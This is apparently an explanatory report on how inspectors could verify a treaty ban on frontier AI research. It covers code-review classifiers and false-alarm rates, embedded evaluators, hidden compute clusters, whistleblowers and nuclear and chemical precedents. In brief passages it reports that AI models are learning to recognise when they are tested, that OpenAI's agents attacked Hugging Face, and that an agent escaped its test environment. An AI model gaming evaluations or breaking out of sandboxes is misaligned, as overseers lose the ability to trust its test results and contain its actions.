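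The review depends on the checks described earlier for large runs, because inspectors must know that the code they read is the code that ran. It also works less well for discoveries that do not look like new code, such as the Chinchilla correction, which amounted to training a smaller model on more text. A reviewer who had never heard of it would have seen an unusual model size and an unusual amount of text, but no unfamiliar algorithm.

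Better training data could get through a training review in the same way. Scher suggests reviewing the data too, for instance under rules that limit how much of it may be AI-generated. Methods for proving which data went into a model still need research, and states would have to agree on what counts as better data. A training review would never cover discoveries about how to use a finished model.

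As a backstop, inspectors could test the finished models. If a run of 10^24 FLOP produced a model that should have taken 10^25, somebody must have found a better method or better data. Scher treats such a result only as a reason to investigate, because nobody can predict very well how capable a model a given run should produce. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes their scores less reliable.

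### How many alarms would be false

Most experiments at a declared laboratory would be innocent, so even a good classifier would mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose that a laboratory runs 10,000 experiments a month, of which ten are restricted. The classifier catches 95% of the restricted experiments and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

real flags = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false flags = 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9

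share of flags that are real = 9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 99.9) = 8.7%

The inspectors would receive about 109 flags a month, or five each working day. A small team could probably keep up, but more than nine times out of ten it would be looking into a legitimate project.

Even if the classifier caught every restricted experiment, the share of flags that are correct would rise only to 9.1%. Cutting the share of permitted experiments it wrongly flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise that figure to 49%. Inspectors should therefore prefer a classifier that rarely flags permitted experiments, even if it misses a few restricted ones, especially since a research programme consists of many experiments and inspectors need to catch only some of them.

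Inspectors could also count flags by team. Suppose the laboratory has 100 teams that each run 100 experiments a month. An innocent team would get one false flag a month on average, and would get five or more in less than 0.4% of months. A team that ran all ten restricted experiments would get about ten flags. If the inspectors investigated only teams with at least five flags, they would almost certainly find the guilty team and would investigate an innocent one about every three months.

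In real laboratories, false alarms would be concentrated in teams whose legal work resembles the illegal kind, and the restricted experiments might be spread across several teams. The 95% figure is also optimistic, because testers would have to measure it on examples they already knew. A violator would be trying to look innocent, and a truly new method might not resemble any of those examples.

If the classifier judges single actions by AI agents, it would raise too many false flags to manage. Agents make a billion or more decisions a month on Anthropic's main internal platform, so a false-flag rate of 1% would produce at least ten million flags a month.

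### An inspector can take the algorithm home

Each false alarm also risks exposing the developer's secrets, because somebody has to look at the flagged work to clear it. Anyone with the skill to recognise a new algorithm could also remember it. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure.

A description of an algorithm is far easier to leak than a trained model. If a sealed facility could leak no more than 1,000 bits a second, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years to get out, while a two-page description of an optimizer would take forty seconds. An inspector could also carry that description out of the facility without any equipment.

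Developers would fear losing their lead. Governments would also worry that inspections could spread the dangerous research they are meant to hold back, because an inspector who discovers a forbidden method learns it, and the government that sent the inspector may learn it too.

Scher's main remedy is an automated review that reports only a finding, such as that a program contains a new training algorithm. People would see the code only if the review flagged it. The finding reveals much less than the code does, but it still reveals some information, since researchers who know that a better method exists are more likely to look for it.

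The two sides would still have to agree on whose machine does the reviewing. The inspectors cannot be sure that a machine belonging to the developer ran the agreed program, while the developer may suspect that one belonging to the inspectors keeps a copy of what it reviews. The trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues proposed for large runs could also hold a reviewing system, but the developer would have to strictly limit the information that leaves the building, because ten thousand yes-or-no answers could in principle carry about 1,250 characters, enough for a short description of an algorithm.

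Cryptography may eventually reduce the need for trust. In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a prototype that can prove that a reply came from a particular model while keeping the model's parameters secret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as the reply itself, which is far too much to prove every reply. If inspectors asked for proofs of one reply in a thousand, chosen at random, the proofs would add 7 to 9% to the chip time used for replies.

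FlashProve would be most useful for the rule that chips may run only approved models, and Anthropic suggests a similar use by regulators. But Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists serious limits. The system handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, roughly a hundred lines of code. It covers a simplified version of the model that never chooses words at random, so an ordinary reply might differ from the one it can prove. It hides the parameters but not the architecture, and a new architecture is among the things a developer would most want to protect.

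A confidential code review needs almost the reverse of what FlashProve offers. The reviewing model could be public, but the code would have to stay secret, and anyone who checks a FlashProve proof needs to have both the question and the answer. Proofs are at least getting faster. According to Anthropic, FlashProve takes about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens, while an earlier system took 14.3 hours with the same model.

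States could set up some of the seven methods soon after an agreement, because records, auditors and registration need legal powers and trained staff more than new technology. Automated code review already works well enough for an honest company that wants to check itself. Scher thinks verifying how chips are used still needs a lot of research and development. So does proving to a hostile government that an automated review was complete and honest.

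### How far the embedded evaluators have got

Two American companies have begun to admit outsiders without a treaty requiring it. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". This would be a large change. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI had previously let outside testers query a model for at most three weeks before its release.

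One argument for inspecting developers from the inside is that inspectors can learn little from a finished model about how it was made. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of nearly finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests would also come too late to catch most algorithmic research, which is over before the model is finished.

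Anthropic has so far gone further than OpenAI. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove information in a few predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

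In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to see that material and report their conclusions. This arrangement does not yet cover every evaluator, since the biosecurity group SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, is also a business partner, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

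A separate project shows how much outsiders can learn about research from inside a company. Between August and October 2026, METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own development, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and received internal data from Anthropic on training compute, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

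No outsider could have worked this out from the size of Anthropic's training runs. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was driving the acceleration risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

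Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about it too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. If cooperative researchers with good access can disagree about how far a company has progressed, inspectors from a suspicious government would probably disagree more.

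METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI's three-week summer pilot. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* says that OpenAI escorted both evaluators on site and lent them devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will see some of the resources its researchers use, including source code, training data and partly trained models.

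Apollo's access is narrower than "employee-like" suggests. Its six staff will have access for four months to material about agreed claims and particular models, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect its intellectual property. The six must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

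The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. The programme's terms support this view, since an employee who could speak only to approved colleagues would struggle to learn of a project that nobody had mentioned. METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it will not cover the smaller experiments.

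### What a rival state would still need

All these evaluators are looking for dangerous models and weak safeguards. None of OpenAI's four assessments is meant to find new training methods, and METR's work at Anthropic was about the pace of progress, not whether particular research was allowed. Anthropic also withholds its model architecture from METR. An inspector could hardly enforce a ban on algorithmic research without seeing the architecture, since such a ban would cover new architectures.

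The companies also choose their evaluators and could stop inviting them. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom American regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Inspectors under a treaty would need a right of access that the laboratory could not withdraw after an unfavourable report.

Trust is the greatest difference. METR and Anthropic are in the same country, and a court could punish an evaluator who passed secrets to a competitor. Rival governments have no such court, and each would expect the other's inspectors to report what they learned. The American public may accept that METR has seen evidence it cannot publish, but the Chinese government would have little reason to accept an American group's assurance that a laboratory had done no restricted research if the laboratory had redacted most of the supporting evidence.

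Embedded evaluators could still test whether the automated methods work, which would help any future inspectorate. With a company's permission, they could take a month of its real experiments, add some that a treaty would forbid, and run a code reviewer over the whole set. This would produce measured rates to replace the invented 95% and 1%, and the company would not have to show its code to anyone new.

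## How undeclared research could be found

Code reviews and resident auditors do not help find research at undeclared sites. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying a ban on AI research. A hidden site could run experiments, as well as AI models that generate research ideas and write the code to test them. Eight H100s are enough for much of the research that Barnett catalogued. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world, though he did not analyse the question in depth.

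Finding such a cluster would not prove a violation. MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone own as many as sixteen H100s without monitoring, so inspectors who found eight would still have to show that somebody had used them for forbidden research. They need to find the research projects themselves, and chips are only one of the clues.

### Three kinds of violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state's secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, with excellent security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. Inspectors might not know that it exists. The second is an established company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that is very good at AI research and generally obeys the law. The third is rogue academics or other people with little money, who might continue their research out of conviction. If they make any progress, Scher expects it to be slow or to come from an entirely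 new approach to AI.

Each would leave different signs:

| Sign | Covert state project | Established company | Poorly funded group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Possibly thousands, missing from the world's accounts | Mostly declared already | A few, which it may own legally |
| Power and cooling | Noticeable at a large site | Known sites | Almost none |
| Money | Secret budgets | Company accounts | Small purchases and rentals |
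| Recruitment | Experts who leave public work | Staff whom inspectors already know | Few or no hires |
| Publications | Experts who stop publishing | Papers that inspectors can review | Some members may publish openly |
| People who talk | Staff, suppliers and officials | Many employees | A handful of committed people |

Companies are the easiest groups to watch, because inspectors know where to look for gaps in their records. Poorly funded groups may reveal themselves, since people who oppose a ban on principle sometimes publish their results or organise events. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared work, and Scher thinks AI inspectors could easily do the same.

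A state project is the most worrying case because it can combine secrecy with talent and hardware. Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a project with many researchers and chips. They are less confident that it would notice a few researchers using common hardware to develop an alternative to today's machine learning.

### What a hidden cluster looks like from outside

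Cooling equipment is the main thing that distinguishes a data centre from other buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one would look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a twelve-metre container, cooled by units much like those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

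The evidence on what satellites can find is limited to one researcher's automated classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better, but their own estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected clusters of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

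Electricity records have similar limits. A utility would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and hundreds of ordinary data centres also draw that much. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. They add that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce more, so a government might be able to power even a very large site without the public grid. By the same estimate, eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, as much as a few electric ovens.

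Accounts of the chip trade set only a loose limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company. It attributes about 1.1 million of these to China, and the rest belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but about a million, which would be a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. Five thousand chips, the low end of what MiniMax's research budget would pay for, are half a percent of that million. Baker and colleagues suggest also using the records of companies that supply other data-centre equipment, along with news reports and social media posts about construction work. These might reveal a big site but are unlikely to reveal a single server in a university basement.

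### Getting people to talk

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to find covert projects. He models rewards on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial fraud 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects. It has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants can stay anonymous, and the law forbids employers to retaliate against them.

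The draft treaty would apply similar protections to AI research. It would cancel any contract that forbids employees from reporting a violation, and governments would offer informants and their families asylum and safe passage. Cash rewards are more awkward, because a government might see them as paying its citizens to betray their country. Asylum is probably the most valuable of these protections. When a government runs the secret project, informants can't put much trust in its promise not to retaliate, so they have to be able to leave.

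Undeclared research is more likely to be exposed when more people know about it. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting a project in a given year, a project with 20 insiders would have an 18% chance of exposure that year, and one with 200 would have an 87% chance. Real insiders are not independent, because a project's leaders choose them for their loyalty and may tell each of them very little.

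Inspectors could also interview researchers who used to do the forbidden work. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but an official's presence would also discourage honest answers. He mentions lie detectors as a possible addition but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable. If a test wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, interviewing 30,000 researchers would produce about 3,000 false suspects.

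Police-style methods might work better against private groups. Officers could pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as buyers of computing time, and see who accepts. With a warrant, inspectors could search homes and computers. They might well find evidence there, because researchers need to record their ideas and results. Scher suggests that an international judge accepted by the host country could approve such searches. This would reduce the risk that local officials protect the suspect or that foreign ones abuse their powers.

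### How many people there are to watch

Intelligence agencies would probably start with people who have the skills to advance frontier AI. David Luan, then the head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a very large amount of compute. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six leading models and used that count to estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff. At the other extreme, about 4.8 million people have taken Andrew Ng's introductory course on machine learning. Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter.

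Researchers' employment could be a useful but noisy sign of undeclared research. Suppose that agencies follow 30,000 researchers and that 2% of them disappear from public work each year because they retire, fall ill or change careers. The agencies would have 600 disappearances to explain, and a secret project that recruited 30 people would add only 5% to that. Thirty disappearances from Luan's group of 150 would be far more obvious.

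The ban would also put many researchers out of work, so the first years would be especially confusing. Scher and colleagues point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying AI researchers to do permitted work would give them less reason to join a secret project and help inspectors keep track of them.

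Scher's estimate that a ban would cut frontier research effort to 1 to 10% of its earlier level is informal. He calls it speculative and says it depends on whether people expect governments to enforce the rules. A tenfold cut in effort also may not slow progress tenfold. If methods improve threefold a year, a hundredfold margin between the compute threshold and the compute needed to train a dangerous model lasts 4.2 years. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, a cut to 10% would extend that to 42 years. If progress slowed only in proportion to the square root of effort, because researchers often duplicate each other's work, the margin would last about 13 years.

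A worldwide average is also a poor guide to the most dangerous project. A threat of prison would deter most companies and academics but not researchers whose own government had ordered the work. Much of the remaining 1 to 10% might therefore be in state laboratories, with good researchers and plenty of chips. As AI systems take over more of the work, such a laboratory would need to recruit fewer people.

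### What nuclear inspectors learn about research

Nuclear inspectors have struggled with undeclared work since at least 1991, when they discovered after the Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme. States responded by negotiating the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and wider access. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997) covers some research that uses no nuclear material. A government must say where it funds or authorises research on making, using or reprocessing nuclear fuel, and describe the work in general terms. It must update this information every year and include its plans for the next ten years.

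The duty has large exceptions. It leaves out theoretical and basic research, and its list of activities covers nuclear fuel and reactors but not bomb design. For private research without nuclear material, governments need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain dangerous wastes.

*Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) traces the weaker rule for private research to objections from several governments. Germany said that many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear activities, and that most of these needed no licence or registration. Japan said governments could not usually obtain such information from companies or guarantee that it was correct. Egypt and Slovakia proposed dropping the requirement to report research that involved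 no nuclear material. Britain insisted that "every reasonable effort" was a serious obligation, while Mexico warned that the phrase might create loopholes.

AI inspectors would face the same difficulty on a larger scale, because private companies do most frontier AI research. The draft treaty addresses this by making each state responsible for preventing anyone in its territory from doing prohibited research. This rule is stronger on paper, but a government would still need to find out what its companies and universities were doing.

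The Additional Protocol doesn't let the IAEA routinely check every declaration. Inspectors can ask about inconsistencies and visit a declared research site, usually with 24 hours' notice. There they may look around, take samples, measure radiation and read production and shipping records. These methods work well for finding uranium that should not be there, but an AI experiment leaves no comparable residue.

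In 2000, South Korean scientists used lasers to enrich a very small amount of uranium, about 200 milligrams, without telling the IAEA. The government disclosed this in 2004, around the time of its first declarations under the Additional Protocol. A legal duty to declare research can therefore reveal work that outsiders would not have noticed, though a government determined to cheat would leave such work out of its declarations.

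### The ban on bomb simulations

The closest precedent for a ban on small AI experiments is Section T of the 2015 nuclear agreement between Iran and six other countries. It banned work that could help develop a nuclear explosive, even if no uranium was involved. VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal* gives two of the section's examples, computer simulations of a nuclear bomb and the design of systems that detonate explosives at several points. Like a small AI experiment, a bomb simulation is a program running on a computer that might have many other uses.

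Section T did not mention the IAEA or explain how anyone would verify compliance with it. Russia argued that the agency therefore had no authority over the section, and its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the subject lay outside the IAEA's competence (Iran News Daily, *IAEA Has No Authority over JCPOA's Section T*). The agency and Western governments disagreed. *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal* (Murphy, 2017) reported that the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said "our tools are limited" and had asked the parties to clarify which technology the section covered and what inspectors could do.

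American experts disagreed about how much this mattered. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) pointed to the IAEA's August 2017 report, which said that verification of Section T was continuing. Albright (2017), in *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, complained that the agency had earlier made only a general statement at best, and that Iran had declared its military sites off limits. Both could be right, because a statement that verification continues does not show what inspectors have checked. Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work* dismissed as alarmist the claims that Iran might be building a bomb, but agreed that a declaration of relevant equipment, checked by inspections, would add confidence.

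Inspecting equipment makes sense when the research needs something unusual, such as special detonators or very fast cameras, but a simulation may need only a computer. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright heads, has tried to get around this problem by reading what Iranian scientists publish. Its survey, *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T*, concludes that Iran is still using computer models to improve its ability to make weapons. Published papers can show what a country's scientists know how to do, but they are weaker evidence of a violation because scientists also study much of the same physics for civilian reasons.

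Suspicions of undeclared research can take years to resolve. Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* notes that suspicions about Iran's earlier weapons work remained unresolved until the IAEA issued a final assessment in 2015. The agency concluded, partly from intelligence from governments, that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive on computers before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009. Its assessment came about six years after the last of these simulations ended. If AI methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of about 700 in six years.

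An AI treaty could avoid some of these problems by naming the inspectors and listing the equipment and records they may examine. The draft treaty names the inspectors, but it leaves the exact boundaries of forbidden research to a body in which the United States and China each have a veto. Those boundaries could become the subject of a dispute like the one over Section T.

### Biopreparat and the missing inspectors

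The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development of biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the research took place at Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people, and the Soviet government declared none of its weapons work.

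The first public clue came from an accident elsewhere in the programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts debated this explanation for more than a decade. Western governments did not learn how large Biopreparat's programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

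Biopreparat is a warning against relying too much on whistleblowers. Suppose that 300 of its employees at any time knew enough to expose it. Over about fifteen years, that comes to one decisive defection per 4,500 person-years. At the same rate, an AI project with 200 insiders would stay secret for about 22 years on average. Soviet citizens could rarely travel abroad, and an offer of asylum might make defection more likely today, but a government hiding AI research could restrict its researchers' travel too.

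Biopreparat could also hide behind medical work because much of the equipment and knowledge was the same, just as a developer could hide restricted experiments among permitted ones. But its researchers had to handle dangerous microbes that could escape and kill people. A failed AI experiment usually leaves only a poor result, although an AI agent that breaks out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could expose a secret laboratory.

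### Inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors and an unusually strong right of access. Any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state cannot refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right.

Governments can suspect a violation and still not request a challenge inspection. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and finished destroying them under international supervision in 2017. In March 2018, a former Russian spy and his daughter were poisoned in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in secret Soviet research. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Russia had never declared any Novichok programme, although one of its chemists, Vil Mirzayanov, had publicly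 described the research in 1992. Britain still did not request a challenge inspection. Governments may hesitate because inspectors who arrive at the wrong building will find nothing, and the suspected state can then claim to have been cleared.

Scher and colleagues borrow the idea for their draft treaty. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. But the inspection would first need the unanimous approval of a council that initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much stronger rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

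The draft also limits challenge inspections to twenty a year in each country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, the power needed for about a hundred H100s. Twenty visits are far too few for a search, so inspectors would have to save them for good tips from informants or intelligence agencies. Even then, a day's notice gives researchers time to delete files, though not to move a large cluster past officials at the gate.

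Hardware may give AI inspectors an advantage over people looking for germ research or bomb simulations. A competitive AI programme may need thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make. A state hiding such a programme would have to acquire, house and power the chips without anyone noticing. Scher and colleagues mention that governments have given the IAEA satellite images and documents that helped to expose undeclared enrichment in Iran. A large AI cluster might be found in the same way. A small team that needs only eight H100s would be harder to find, like the Iranian scientists with their simulations.

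### Keeping capable models out of reach

Governments that cannot find a secret project might still deny it what it needs. Scher first suggests preventing the development of AI systems that can do restricted research. An agreement might, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a new model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and the leading companies already use their models for much of their own research, so the suggestion comes late.

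Another option is to stop capable models from spreading. Companies could improve their security, although a determined state would need to steal a model only once. Governments could discourage the release of models that anyone can download. In the nearest precedent Scher finds, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, decided in 2013 to include software for breaking into computers in those controls.

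Developers could also keep their algorithms and training data secret. Outsiders would then have to rely on published methods, which Scher thinks may be several months behind the best private ones. If methods improve tenfold a year, a project using methods six months old would need about 3.2 times as much compute to get the same result. Secrecy would slow a hidden project at the start, but the project could later make its own discoveries and keep them secret too.
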